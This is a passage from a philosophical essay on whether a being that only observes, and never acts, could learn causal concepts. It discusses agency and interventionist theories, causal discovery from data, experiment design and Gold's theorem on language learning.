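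Anscombe, in *Causality and Determination*, credits observers with even more. She thinks we first learn about causes by learning to speak, because many ordinary verbs are already causal, such as push, carry, burn and knock over. A child learns to report that somebody drank up the milk or that the dog made a funny noise, and learns the general word "cause" later. Hume asks for a single case in which we can observe a cause at work, and she offers cutting and drinking. If he rejects those, she replies, he should also deny that we see billiard balls approach each other, since by the same standard we see only a round white patch changing its position.

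Anscombe's account gives the speaker's own actions no special role, so a talking tree could presumably learn the same verbs. But everyone who has learned them has also pushed and carried things, and her account doesn't settle what "push" would mean to someone who never had. Talking is also a way of acting, so a tree that talks is not a pure observer. If it warns its neighbour about a falling branch, it changes what the neighbour believes, perhaps on purpose.

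### Causes as means to an end

Some philosophers have built action into the meaning of "cause". In *Causal Interactionism*, Van Aken (2018) traces this approach to R. G. Collingwood, who in 1940 described a practical sense of the word, in which a cause is something an agent can use to produce or prevent something else. In 1955 Douglas Gasking compared causes to recipes. According to *The Causation Recipe*, an article defending the idea, he held that people say A causes B where they could produce an A as a means to producing a B. G. H. von Wright made the connection explicit in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*, he thought that "p causes q" means that I could bring about q if I could do p.

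The best-known version came from Peter Menzies and Huw Price in 1993. They held that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. In terms of probabilities, A causes B if B is more likely when an agent freely chooses to make A happen than it is otherwise. On the panel with the lamp and the buzzer, choosing to turn on the lamp makes the buzzer more likely only if the lamp drives the buzzer, so the lamp wouldn't count as a cause if a hidden fluctuation drove both.

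Menzies and Price compared learning the concept of cause to learning "red". An adult teaches a child the word by pointing to red things rather than defining it, and the child notices how those things look alike. Similarly, they said, everyone has experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, and these experiences serve as samples of "bringing about".

Menzies and Price's theory agrees with Reid that the concept comes from acting, but it doesn't require anyone to feel a power passing from the will to the arm, so Hume's arguments against that feeling mostly don't apply to it. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) explains that he and Menzies meant "experience" in the sense used in a job advertisement for a teacher, where it means having taught rather than having watched lessons. Dummett's tree has only watched, so it lacks experience in this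 sense.

### Is the agency theory circular?

Bringing something about is a way of causing it, so defining "cause" in terms of bringing things about seems circular.

Von Wright replied that an action and its result have a logical connection rather than a causal one. If the window is still shut, I haven't opened it, whatever I did with my arm, because the window's being open is part of what "opening the window" means. He accepted that human action must then be as basic a concept as causation. That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that people are part of nature and that their actions have causes and effects like everything else.

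Menzies and Price relied on the comparison with "red". If a learner can pick up "bringing about" from samples, they don't need a causal concept first. Price later preferred a different reply, to stop trying to define causation. He describes his project as a kind of anthropology that asks why creatures like us talk about causes. An anthropologist can describe early humans grunting "red" when they have the experience of seeing red, although they have no idea of "an experience of seeing red". Likewise, the people who first used causal words had to be agents but didn't have to think of themselves as agents. The anthropologist can use causal language to describe them without circularity.

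I think Price's reply works, but if the theory no longer defines "cause", it cannot rule out by definition that non-agents have the concept. It becomes an account of how people acquired the concept, and some other creature might have acquired it differently.

### Earthquakes nobody can cause

Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can move a continental plate. Von Wright had already considered a similar example, the eruption of Vesuvius that destroyed Pompeii. He broke it down into smaller causal connections of kinds that people know from experience: a stone that falls on someone's head from a great height kills them, and a roof collapses under a heavy enough load. Menzies and Price appealed to the resemblance between real plates and models that seismologists can build and manipulate. If the real plates resemble the models in the right respects,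 we can infer that they cause earthquakes too.

The American philosopher James Woodward objected to this in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*. Small models often look like the real thing but behave differently, because processes that hardly matter in a tank can matter a lot at the scale of a continent. A model is a good guide only if the same causal processes are at work in both. But the theory uses resemblance to explain causation, so it becomes circular if resemblance has to be explained by shared causal processes.

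Price answers that everybody has this problem. Woodward also believes that there are causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, so he must have some grounds for extending the concept that far. Perhaps he relies on symmetries in physics, such as the principle that a process works the same way wherever it happens. Menzies and Price can use whatever principles he uses. This seems right, although Menzies and Price originally wanted to reduce causation to something non-causal, and Woodward never did.

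### Would there be causes without us?

Agency theories also seem to imply that there were no causes before there were agents. Menzies and Price again replied by comparing causation to colour. Even if "red" means roughly "looks red to normal human observers", sunsets were red before anyone saw them, because we apply our own standards when we talk about the distant past. In the same way, we can say that an asteroid caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, even if we have the concept of cause only because we are agents.

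Price compares causation to being a foreigner. Foreigners are real, and we can discover facts about them, such as where they live. But people across the border correctly call us foreigners too. Price argues that agents who experienced time in the opposite direction would likewise disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects.

He also gives a more familiar case that Woodward had discussed. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but nobody says the stranger caused the death by staying home, because nobody treats such a visit as a serious possibility. Woodward grants that this is a little subjective.

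Price's answer is stricter than Dummett's. He says creatures that are not agents, like Dummett's tree, lack what it takes to use the concept of cause. He compares them to a people with no tribes or nations, who could not use the word "foreigner" because the rule for using it requires the speaker to belong to some group.

### Woodward's interventions

Woodward's main objection to the agency theory is that free action doesn't reliably pick out causes. Suppose an experimenter freely sets the needle of a barometer, but checks the atmospheric pressure first and sets the needle to match. Storms will follow low readings, though the needle doesn't cause storms. Or suppose a doctor freely gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because being treated encourages them.

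The problem is the way the experimenter and the doctor acted. Woodward therefore replaces free action with a technical notion of intervention. Pearl had described intervening as replacing a variable's equation and leaving the others alone. Woodward, in work partly with Christopher Hitchcock, instead sets out what an event must be like to count as an intervention. Call the event I. It is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions, which are illustrated here with somebody lighting the lamp (X) from a battery to see whether the buzzer (Y) sounds:

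1. I is the only cause of X. The battery alone decides whether the lamp is on, and the old wiring no longer has any influence on it.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. Connecting the battery mustn't shake the panel and set off the buzzer. The useless drug fails this condition, because being treated helps the patients directly.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter mustn't wait for the casing to hum before connecting the battery, if the hum comes from the fluctuation that drives the buzzer. The barometer experiment fails here.
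4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y. The battery mustn't drain or boost the power supply that feeds the buzzer.

X then causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in the circumstances in question.

None of these conditions requires an agent. If rust cuts the lamp's circuit, and the rust has nothing to do with the buzzer or anything that drives it, that is an intervention too. Scientists call such events natural experiments. The intervention also doesn't have to be one that anyone could carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physically possible way to change its pull on the sea without breaking the second condition, because any object massive enough to move the moon might pull on the sea as well. Woodward thinks it is enough that we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the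 tides if only the moon's pull were different.

The word "cause" appears throughout the conditions, so they can't explain causation to someone who has no idea of it. Woodward admits this but argues that the circularity is harmless. To check that the battery meets the conditions, the experimenter needs to know various causal facts about the battery, but not whether the lamp drives the buzzer, which is what the experiment tests. Strandin (2020) argues in *Taking Control* that the circularity is vicious and that Woodward hasn't said what causation is, but keeps part of the theory as an account of what interventions are and why they are good evidence. Strandin's criticism matters less to the question of how a learner could *first* get the idea of cause, since nobody learns the concept by reading the four conditions.

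Price accepts the barometer and drug examples, and thinks Woodward is right to ask for more than a free act. He again compares causation to colour. People usually trust their eyes, but learn to correct their judgment when the lighting is odd. Similarly, they could start by trusting their own actions and learn to correct for cases like the useless drug.

Price resists the idea that interventions are a feature of nature, the same for everyone. He imagines a distant region of space that we can reach only through two wormholes. Two clocks sent there, one through each wormhole, run in opposite directions in time when they arrive. What we could change there, and how, would depend on which wormhole we used. If Woodward appeals to our standpoint as agents to settle which events in that region are causes, he concedes Price's point. If he says that there is a fact of the matter regardless of our standpoint,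 he can't say how anyone would know it. The example is far-fetched and concerns only the direction of causation, but it suggests that taking agents out of the definition may not remove them from the concept altogether.

Woodward agrees that human beings developed the concept of cause because there were things they could manipulate, but he points out that acting isn't enough. An animal might learn that pressing a lever brings food, yet expect nothing when a falling branch presses the same lever. A more sophisticated animal would also understand what happens when another animal presses it. Only an agent that recognises the same relationship when nobody is acting has what Woodward calls a fully causal viewpoint. Dummett's tree, by contrast, starts with knowledge of events like falling branches and has never pressed a lever.

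### An angel on a Berliner's shoulder

Price returned to the difference between observers and agents in a reply to the philosopher Jenann Ismael. Ismael had tried to explain why people feel that they can affect the future but not the past. Part of her answer was that people are part of the world rather than outside spectators of it, and what they know affects what they do.

Price, in *The practical arrow*, argues that being part of the world does not make an observer an agent. He borrows the angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire* and imagines each one sitting on the shoulder of somebody in Berlin, trying to predict what that person will do. The angels have no desires about the material world and make no decisions in it. Price then supposes that an angel's presence disturbs its human in ways the angel can't foresee, so that some of its predictions are self-defeating. The angel now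 affects what it observes but still doesn't act. Finally, he imagines a mind that watches its own body in the same way. Control "simply isn't one of its words," even though it has plenty of information about itself.

The next example shows what such a mind would miss. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a certain kind of doughnut. An angel who hopes that a woman grew up there has reason to hope she picks the doughnut, because her choice would be evidence that she did. But it would make no sense for *her* to pick the doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten where she grew up. If parents choose to raise a child in Berlin, the child will probably develop the craving, but if an experimenter gives somebody the craving, there is no reason to expect that the person grew up in Berlin. The childhood causes the craving, and not the other way round,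 because the correlation holds when an agent sets the childhood but not when an agent sets the craving.

Price has shown that the angel lacks the point of view of someone making a decision, but it is less clear that the angel lacks the idea of cause. The angel can watch people in Berlin act, so it could learn the result of an intervention without making one. For example, it could see the experimenter give people cravings at random, notice that cravings no longer correlate with a Berlin childhood, and conclude that cravings don't cause people to have grown up there. Price could reply that the angel understands this only as one more pattern in what people do. But this pattern separates causes from mere signs, and the angel could use it to predict the result of the next intervention. Dummett's tree is worse off if there are no agents where it lives, though a natural event, such as rust cutting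 a wire, might still serve as an intervention.

### What a causal claim means and how anyone learns it

It is tempting to argue that since causal claims are about interventions, only a being that intervenes can learn them. The argument needs a further premise:

1. A causal claim is a claim about what would happen under an intervention.
2. Nobody can learn what would happen under an intervention without intervening.
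3. So a being that never intervenes cannot learn any causal claim.

The second line does not follow from the first, because what a claim is about can differ from what counts as evidence for it. Historians make claims about the Roman Empire without having been there, and we know that the moon causes tides although nobody has moved it to check. Woodward accepts the first line but explicitly rejects the second. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had accused theories like his of treating one way of testing causal claims as the only one. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he replies that purely observational data can confirm a causal claim, but that the claim is still about what *would* happen if somebody intervened.

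The second line is false as a premise about particular causal facts. A reader of the engineer's notebook can learn what happens when somebody forces the lamp on, and Price's angel can learn it by watching the engineer. A weaker premise, that *somebody* must have intervened, would not rule out a passive learner. Even that premise is doubtful, because natural experiments and the tides suggest that people can learn causes when nobody has intervened.

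The premise is more plausible if it concerns the concept of cause rather than particular facts. Perhaps a being that had never intervened could not understand what an intervention was, or therefore the claims that the evidence supported. Dummett comes close to saying this about our own concept, but he only states it as a belief while discussing another topic, and he then allows the tree a concept of its own. Menzies and Price describe how an agent could get the concept by acting. To show that this is the only way to get it, they would have to rule out Anscombe's view that it can be learned through language, and the possibility, raised by Cheng, that learners assume from the start that causes have powers.

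The comparison with colour does not seem to fill the gap. Someone who has never seen anything cannot know what red looks like, but can know that ripe tomatoes are red, that drivers stop at red lights, and that sighted people can tell red from green at a glance. If the tree is in the same position, it does not know what it is like to make things happen, but it can still know a great deal about what causes what.

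Price's rule about foreigners has a similar weakness. A visitor from a people without tribes couldn't call anyone a foreigner from her own point of view, but she could learn exactly whom each tribe calls foreign and predict who will be stopped at the border. Whether she has the concept depends on how much we require for having it. Nobody in this debate seems to have shown that she, or the tree, must lack anything needed to answer correctly.

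The weaker conclusion that acting makes causes easier to learn does have some support. Woodward suggests that people treat their own voluntary actions as interventions by default, without knowing anything about the four conditions. They can usually feel the difference between a voluntary action, such as pouring milk into their coffee, and an accident, such as spilling it. Someone who flips a switch in an unfamiliar house and sees a light come on will conclude that the switch controls the light. They will usually be right, because their decision to flip it had nothing to do with anything else that might have turned on the light.

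Strandin also thinks that manipulation plays a unique part in how we come to know causes, and he sketches an explanation of how it does. He rejects the view that an experiment teaches us only by letting us see different things, which would mean it doesn't matter whether we do the manipulating ourselves. If he is right, acting offers something that watching does not, but it doesn't follow that watching can never be enough.

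Woodward's suggestion points to one advantage of acting. The engineer's notebook was useless without a column marking which entries the engineer had forced. A person who flips switches already knows what to put in that column, because people can generally tell what they did on purpose from what merely happened. A tree watching the same person would have to work out which changes were deliberate, and whether anything that prompted them could also have turned on the light.

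## What can data settle without an experiment?

Causes are unusually hard to identify by observation alone when there are only two variables. The log of the lamp and the buzzer, for example, fitted three different wirings equally well. With a third variable, an observer that can't intervene, like Dummett's tree, can sometimes work out the direction of causation, but only by assuming something about how causes show up in data.

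### Chains, forks and colliders

If the panel also has a fan, we can write X for the lamp, Y for the buzzer and Z for the fan. Several causal structures are possible with the buzzer between the other two.

In a chain, X → Y → Z, the lamp drives the buzzer and the buzzer drives the fan. Suppose a coin toss sets the lamp, the buzzer copies the lamp with probability 0.8, and the fan copies the buzzer with probability 0.8. The lamp and the fan then agree in 68% of entries (0.8² + 0.2²), so they are correlated. But among the entries in which the buzzer is sounding, the fan is running in 80%, whether the lamp is on or off. Once you know the buzzer's state, checking the lamp tells you nothing more about the fan.

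In a fork, X ← Y → Z, a coin toss sets the buzzer, and the lamp and the fan each copy it with probability 0.8. Again, the lamp and the fan agree in 68% of entries, and the fan runs in 80% of the entries where the buzzer sounds, whether or not the lamp is on.

A collider, X → Y ← Z, behaves differently. Separate coin tosses set the lamp and the fan, and the buzzer sounds if at least one of them is on. The lamp and the fan are independent over the whole log, but dependent among the entries where the buzzer sounds. In those entries, the fan is always on when the lamp is off, but only half the time when the lamp is on.

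| Graph | Lamp and fan, over the whole log | Lamp and fan, once we know the buzzer's state |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| Fork, X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| Collider, X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent |

The chain and the fork both imply X ⟂ Z | Y, where ⟂ means "is independent of", and no other independence, so they are Markov equivalent. In the chain, the probability of an entry with values x, y and z is P(x)P(y | x)P(z | y). In the fork, it is P(y)P(x | y)P(z | y). P(x)P(y | x) and P(y)P(x | y) both equal the probability of x and y together, so a fork can generate any log that a chain can. The reversed chain, X ← Y ← Z, can too. The collider implies X ⟂ Z instead, which is why it can be told apart from the other three.

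Mooij and colleagues give a more everyday example of a collider. A flat battery and a broken starter motor are unrelated across all cars, and either will stop a car from starting. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find the two related, because if the battery is fine, the starter is much more likely to be broken. The mechanic could easily mistake this relationship for a causal link. Statisticians call the problem selection bias.

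In *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) sort all 25 causal graphs on three variables into 11 groups. Graphs in the same group cannot be told apart without an experiment. Only the graph with no arrows and the three colliders each have a group to themselves. The six graphs that connect every pair of variables all share one group, so observation gives no information about the direction of any of their arrows.

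With more variables, a collider can also determine the direction of an arrow next to it. If X and Y both cause Z, and Z causes W, an observer can recover the whole graph. If W caused Z instead, W would be independent of X, but the two are correlated.

All this relies on the causal Markov and faithfulness assumptions. The Markov assumption is that, once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything except its own effects. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independences beyond the ones this implies. Eberhardt (2013) explains in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* that the Markov assumption lets us infer a causal connection from a correlation, and faithfulness lets us infer the lack of a causal connection from the lack of a correlation. In the simplest case, researchers also assume that there are no causal loops and that the measured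 variables have no hidden common causes.

Faithfulness can fail, for example if the collider is rewired so that the buzzer sounds when exactly one of the lamp and the fan is on. Flipping the lamp now changes the buzzer every time. But the fan is on half the time, so the buzzer sounds in half the entries with the lamp on and half the entries with it off. An observer who trusts faithfulness will conclude that no arrow connects the lamp and the buzzer. Defenders reply that for certain kinds of model such a perfect balance has probability zero. Eberhardt notes that philosophers have had little sympathy for this defence.

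### The causal hierarchy theorem

How far could a cleverer observer get? Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove a general limit. Following Pearl, they sort questions about a system into three layers:

1. Seeing: how likely is y, given that we observe x? This is P(y | x).
2. Doing: how likely is y if somebody forces x? This is P(y | do(x)).
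3. Imagining: this patient took the drug and died, so would she have lived without it? Such questions are called counterfactuals.

A fully specified structural causal model answers every question in all three layers. Write M ∼ᵢ M′ when two models give the same answers throughout layer i, and let M\* be the true model. Layer j *collapses* to a lower layer i if every model that matches M\* on layer i also matches it on layer j:

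M\* ∼ᵢ M implies M\* ∼ⱼ M, for every model M with the same observable variables.

If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, correlations would settle every question about interventions. By the causal hierarchy theorem, the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so the layers almost always stay distinct.

"Almost always" means that if somebody drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be zero. Such models do exist. For example, if a coin toss sets a switch and a light copies the switch without fail, experiments settle all the counterfactuals. The "almost" applies only to the step from doing to imagining. Layer 2 *never* collapses to layer 1, because for every model there is another that generates exactly the same observations but implies a different result for some intervention.

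Bareinboim and colleagues construct a pair of this kind. In their example, half the patients in a set of medical records took a treatment, and half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. The obvious explanation is that the treatment does nothing, in which case P(recovery | do(treatment)) is 1/2.

In the rival model, each patient has two hidden traits, set by two fair coin flips. Patients take the treatment if their coins match. Patients whose first coin is heads recover with or without it. The treatment would also cure anyone with tails first and heads second, but these patients never take it because their coins don't match. The records look exactly as before. But if somebody treated everyone, three quarters would recover.

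More records or a faster computer would not help, just as a longer log did not help with the lamp and the buzzer. Under both models, exactly one quarter of patients fall into each of the four categories (treated or not, recovered or not), so even a perfect estimate of P(X, Y) does not determine the effect of treatment. Researchers say that the effect is not identifiable from this kind of data.

The theorem doesn't rule out what the observer just did with the collider, because it applies to an observer who assumes almost nothing about the true model. The observer of the collider assumed faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and the model with two coins breaks both assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues cite Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" and warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result.

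Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that an observer cannot, even in principle, statistically verify assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions.

### Reading direction from the noise

Under stronger assumptions, data can settle even which of two variables is the cause. Suppose X is the roll of one die and Y is X plus the roll of a second die, so X is the cause.

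When we predict Y, the sum of two dice, from X, the first die, the best guess is X + 3.5. The error is equally likely to be anything from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of one, whatever X is. When we predict X from Y, the best guess is Y/2. If Y is 2, both dice show 1 and the guess is exactly right, but if Y is 7, the first die could show anything from 1 to 6. So the error depends on the input when we predict the cause from the effect, but not when we predict the effect from the cause.

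Bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise removes this clue. Let X and N be independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = X + N. Then X also equals Y/2 plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/2 that is independent of Y, so both directions fit perfectly. But Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that observation identifies the whole causal graph if all the relations are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. Eberhardt points out that researchers can get the same guarantee without the assumptions about linearity and noise by running a set of experiments.

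Nonlinear relationships can also help show which variable is the cause. In an additive-noise model, Y = f(X) + E, where the noise E is independent of X. Changing X therefore shifts the distribution of Y up or down without changing its shape. In the other direction, the shape of the distribution of X usually changes with Y, except in special cases such as the linear-Gaussian one. The method of Hoyer and colleagues (2009) uses this difference. It fits a curve predicting Y from X, measures how strongly the errors depend on X, repeats both steps with the variables swapped, and picks the direction with the weaker dependence.

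Mooij and colleagues tried this on 95 of their 100 real cause-effect pairs, including altitude and temperature. It picked the right direction 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, where guessing would get 50%. When they also used the program's confidence to rank its answers, it scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. They say they would need more pairs for a statistically significant result. A rival family of methods had reached about 80% on an earlier, smaller collection but did much worse on this one. Two of its original versions could fall to chance when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of one billionth, which suggests that these versions had been relying partly on how people had rounded the numbers.

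Even 63% depends on simplifying the problem. The researchers assumed there was no confounding, feedback or selection bias, so the program only had to choose between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". They don't claim that it can tell a cause from a confounder, which is what a doctor or an economist usually wants to know.

### What an experiment adds

The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended in the 1930s that a random device decide who or what gets a treatment. Like a coin toss for the lamp, the device prevents anything else from influencing the treatment, including confounders nobody has thought of. Anything that still varies with the treatment, beyond chance, must be one of its effects.

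One experiment on the middle variable, the buzzer, is enough to separate the two chains and the fork. The experimenter sets the buzzer by coin toss and checks whether the lamp and the fan still follow it. If the lamp drives the buzzer and the buzzer drives the fan, only the fan will follow. If the chain runs backwards, only the lamp will, and if the buzzer drives both, as in the fork, both will.

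With many variables, the obvious procedure of varying one while holding all the others fixed soon requires an impractical number of experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines consider ten genes, each with a high, medium or low level of activity. Testing every pair at every setting of the other eight genes could take 295,245 experiments, but they prove that nine are enough.

In general, N − 1 experiments suffice for N variables (when N is more than 2) if each one randomises a single variable and the researcher records all the others. Their proof combines experiments with the passive methods:

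1. The researcher randomises one variable and uses the independences among the others to find which of *them* have a direct connection. This doesn't show which way the arrows point.
2. Randomising each variable in turn shows the direction of its arrows. If a neighbour still varies with it, the arrow points to the neighbour. Otherwise, it comes from the neighbour.
3. The last variable needs no experiment of its own, because its neighbours have all had theirs.

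The researcher can use far fewer experiments by randomising several variables at once, each independently of the others. The same three philosophers show in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012) that log₂(N) + 1 experiments then suffice, rounding the logarithm down. That makes four experiments for eight variables, and ten instead of 999 for a thousand. With eight variables, the researcher can number them from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose last digit is 1. Any two variables differ in some digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone, which shows whether there is an arrow from the randomised variable to the other. A fourth round of pure observation shows which remaining pairs have an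 arrow the other way and which have none.

These are worst-case numbers, and they assume perfect data, no loops and no hidden common causes. A lucky first choice can settle a three-variable graph in one experiment. But choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't lower the worst case of N − 1, so a learner could follow a list someone else wrote in advance and have the same guarantee.

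### When acting is not enough

When variables have hidden common causes, randomising one variable at a time may not show which variables affect each other directly. Eberhardt considers three variables in which x causes y and y causes z. One hidden variable affects both x and z, and another affects both y and z. Randomising x doesn't show whether x also affects z directly, because x affects z through y either way. Randomising y removes that indirect effect, but the hidden cause of x and z still makes them vary together. Eberhardt gives two models, one with a direct effect of x on z and one without, that predict identical results for every experiment on a single variable. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to randomise x and y at the same time.

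Assuming that all the effects are linear can replace that experiment, because strengths then multiply along a path. Suppose separate experiments give a strength of 0.5 for x on y and 0.4 for y on z. The path through y then accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If randomising x shows a total effect of 0.5 on z, the direct effect of x on z must be the remaining 0.3.

Eberhardt also constructs a model with the direct arrow that *no* experiment on x, y and z can distinguish from a model without it. Detecting the arrow would require holding the hidden variables fixed too. He concludes that randomised trials can't be a gold standard on their own, because they too need assumptions about the system. We don't know how often such cases occur in nature, and this one violates faithfulness. It is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that experiments need no assumptions than against ordinary trials.

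Real actions are often less precise than the ones in these proofs. Randomising the lamp and the fan with separate coins can show which of them sets off the buzzer, but if one switch controls both, the experimenter can't tell, however many times they flip it.

Actions can also have confounders. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give a drug to most patients with high blood pressure and to few others. Nobody knows that only people with a natural resistance to the disease get high blood pressure, or that the drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't. An official who saw these figures might order the drug for everybody. Survival would then be 25%, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The doctors chose well for their own patients, but they could have treated people for decades without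 learning what the drug does to those without the resistance, because they rarely varied the treatment independently of blood pressure.

### Experiments nobody designed

Researchers cannot randomise the moon's position or which countries go to war, but they can look for natural experiments, like the rust that cut the lamp's circuit. *Causal Inference (CI)* (2023), a review of the year on Pearl's blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, mentions the Nobel prize in economics that David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens received for their work on cause and effect in such cases.

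Angrist used the Vietnam-era US draft lottery to study how military service affected men's later earnings. Comparing veterans with other men would be misleading, because men who volunteered may already have had worse job prospects. But the lottery randomly assigned draft numbers to dates of birth. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of men with low numbers served and 20% of men with high numbers did, and that the low-number group later earned $200 a year less on average. If the number affected earnings only through service, the extra 20% who served account for the whole gap. Service therefore lowered their earnings by about $200/0.2, or $1,000 a year each.

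Some men with low numbers may have stayed in college to avoid the draft, and college affects earnings too. The lottery would then affect earnings by a route other than service, which would break Woodward's second condition. The lottery guarantees only that the numbers were random, so an economist has to use knowledge of how people behaved to argue that the other assumptions hold.

In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich goes further and argues that science doesn't need interventions to uncover causal structure and that interventions don't generally give better evidence, drawing on studies from across the sciences that involve none. The results above support the first claim, since observation plus the right assumptions can identify a causal graph. The second is harder to accept as a general claim. Assigning a treatment by coin toss rules out unknown influences on who gets it, whereas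 someone who relies on observation has to assume there are none or find a case where chance assigned the treatment, such as a lottery.

### Can the assumptions themselves be learned?

If causal conclusions need causal assumptions, a learner has to get those assumptions from somewhere. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) objects to the view that everything a machine needs is in the data. He calls this view radical empiricism and traces it to Hume, among others. He grants that it may describe evolution correctly, but gives three reasons why it is a bad strategy for machine learning.

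Pearl's first reason is that evolution is too slow. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, people had to act on sparse and unreliable data, and could do so only because they already had models of how epidemics spread. Choosing which experiment to run also takes a theory of what each one might show. His second reason is that a machine must store what it learns in a form that supports the questions people will ask, and a table of conditional probabilities can't be used to answer questions about actions. His third is that people want explanations and advice in terms of cause and effect.

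The hierarchy theorem supports only the second reason. The first and third are about speed and convenience, and someone could accept both and still think a machine might eventually learn all this by itself.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Pearl along those lines in an exchange that appears with the blog version of Pearl's *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020). Babies and chimpanzees come to understand causes before, or without, being taught theories. Bengio suggested that they learn from observations that include the effects of interventions, their own or other agents'. He wrote that these observations are still data, but "of a richer kind" than purely statistical models use. A learner with records of interventions gets past the theorem's first barrier because it already has some knowledge from layer 2.

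Pearl answered that a baby and a chimpanzee with the same experiences, including playful experiments, would not reach the same understanding, because the baby starts with a richer inborn "template" for organising experience. Bengio agreed, and said machine-learning researchers would call this template an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some conclusions over others. By the end they agreed on almost everything except how much the template has to contain.

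Some of it may be learnable. *Learning to Learn Causal Models* (Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2010) describes a learner that infers a causal model for each of several objects and a general schema of what the models have in common, then uses the schema to learn about new objects faster. *Learning a Theory of Causality* (Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum) applies the idea to causality itself. Its learner starts with a logical language that can express the principles of causal graphs and a range of alternatives, rather than with the principles themselves. It looks for the general theory that, together with a specific model of each system, best accounts for which events occur together, and it arrives at the correct theory relatively quickly.

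That is a real reply to Pearl, because the learner starts with much less than a ready-made theory of causation. But the researchers still chose a language that could express the right theory, and assumed that one theory covers all the systems. A learner whose language could not express that theory could not have found it in the same data.

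## Does learning theory favour a learner that can ask questions?

Learners can also fail at tasks that don't involve causes, such as learning a grammar, because they lack the right data. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out exactly what can be learned from some kinds of data. Several of their results compare a learner that takes whatever examples it gets with one that chooses its own.

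### Learning a language from its sentences

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language just by hearing it. He treated a language as the set of its grammatical sentences. The learner receives one item at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes, though it need not know when it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit.

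He compared two sources of data. A *text* contains only sentences of the language, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every sentence appears eventually. An *informant* goes through all possible strings and labels each one as belonging to the language or not.

For example, suppose every sentence is a row of a's. Language 1 contains only "a", language 2 contains "a" and "aa", language 3 adds "aaa", and so on. There is also an infinite language that contains every row of a's. The learner knows that the target is one of these languages.

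No learner can identify all of these languages from text. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a proof that amounts to a recipe for fooling any learner:

1. Repeat "a" until the learner guesses language 1. If it never does, it has failed on language 1.
2. Add "aa", and repeat both sentences until the learner guesses language 2.
3. Add "aaa", and carry on in the same way for ever.

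A learner that keeps up with this changes its guess infinitely often. The text then eventually includes every row of a's, so the target is the infinite language, and the learner never settles on it. If the learner instead settles on the infinite language at some stage, the text gains no new sentences, so the target is a finite language and the learner is wrong.

The task is easy with an informant. The learner guesses the infinite language until the informant labels a row as wrong. After that, it guesses the smallest language containing every row labelled as right so far.

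The same difficulty arises for any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Johnson stresses that the difficulty comes from how the languages overlap, not from how complicated each one is. If no two languages shared a sentence, a single sentence would identify the target, even if there were infinitely many languages.

An informant, which tells the learner whether strings belong to the language, helps by supplying negative examples rather than by letting the learner choose. Gold considered three kinds of informant, including one that lets the learner pick the strings, and all three make the same classes of languages learnable. With unlimited time, a learner that can't choose will still see every string it might have asked about.

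### Do children need to hear what is wrong?

Adults rarely tell children which sentences are ungrammatical, so many linguists and psychologists have thought of children as learning from text. Some have used Gold's theorem to support the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that what children hear is too little to explain the grammar they acquire. The version that Johnson examines goes roughly like this:

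1. If nothing limits which languages a child can guess, the child needs negative examples to learn one.
2. Children don't get negative examples.
3. They learn their language anyway.
4. So something limits their guesses, and it must be innate.

For example, a child might guess a language that contains all of English plus sentences like "Kicked Mary the boy". Nothing she heard from English speakers would contradict that guess.

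The philosophers Fiona Cowie and Jesse Prinz replied that children get negative evidence indirectly. A child who expects to hear sentences like "Kicked Mary the boy", and never does, can drop the rule that led her to expect them. Johnson agrees that this could solve the problem with the English example, but points out that Gold's theorem still applies, because it covers every possible learner, including one that draws conclusions from what it hasn't heard. In the example with the a's, a learner that rejects the infinite language because no long rows have turned up may not have waited long enough.

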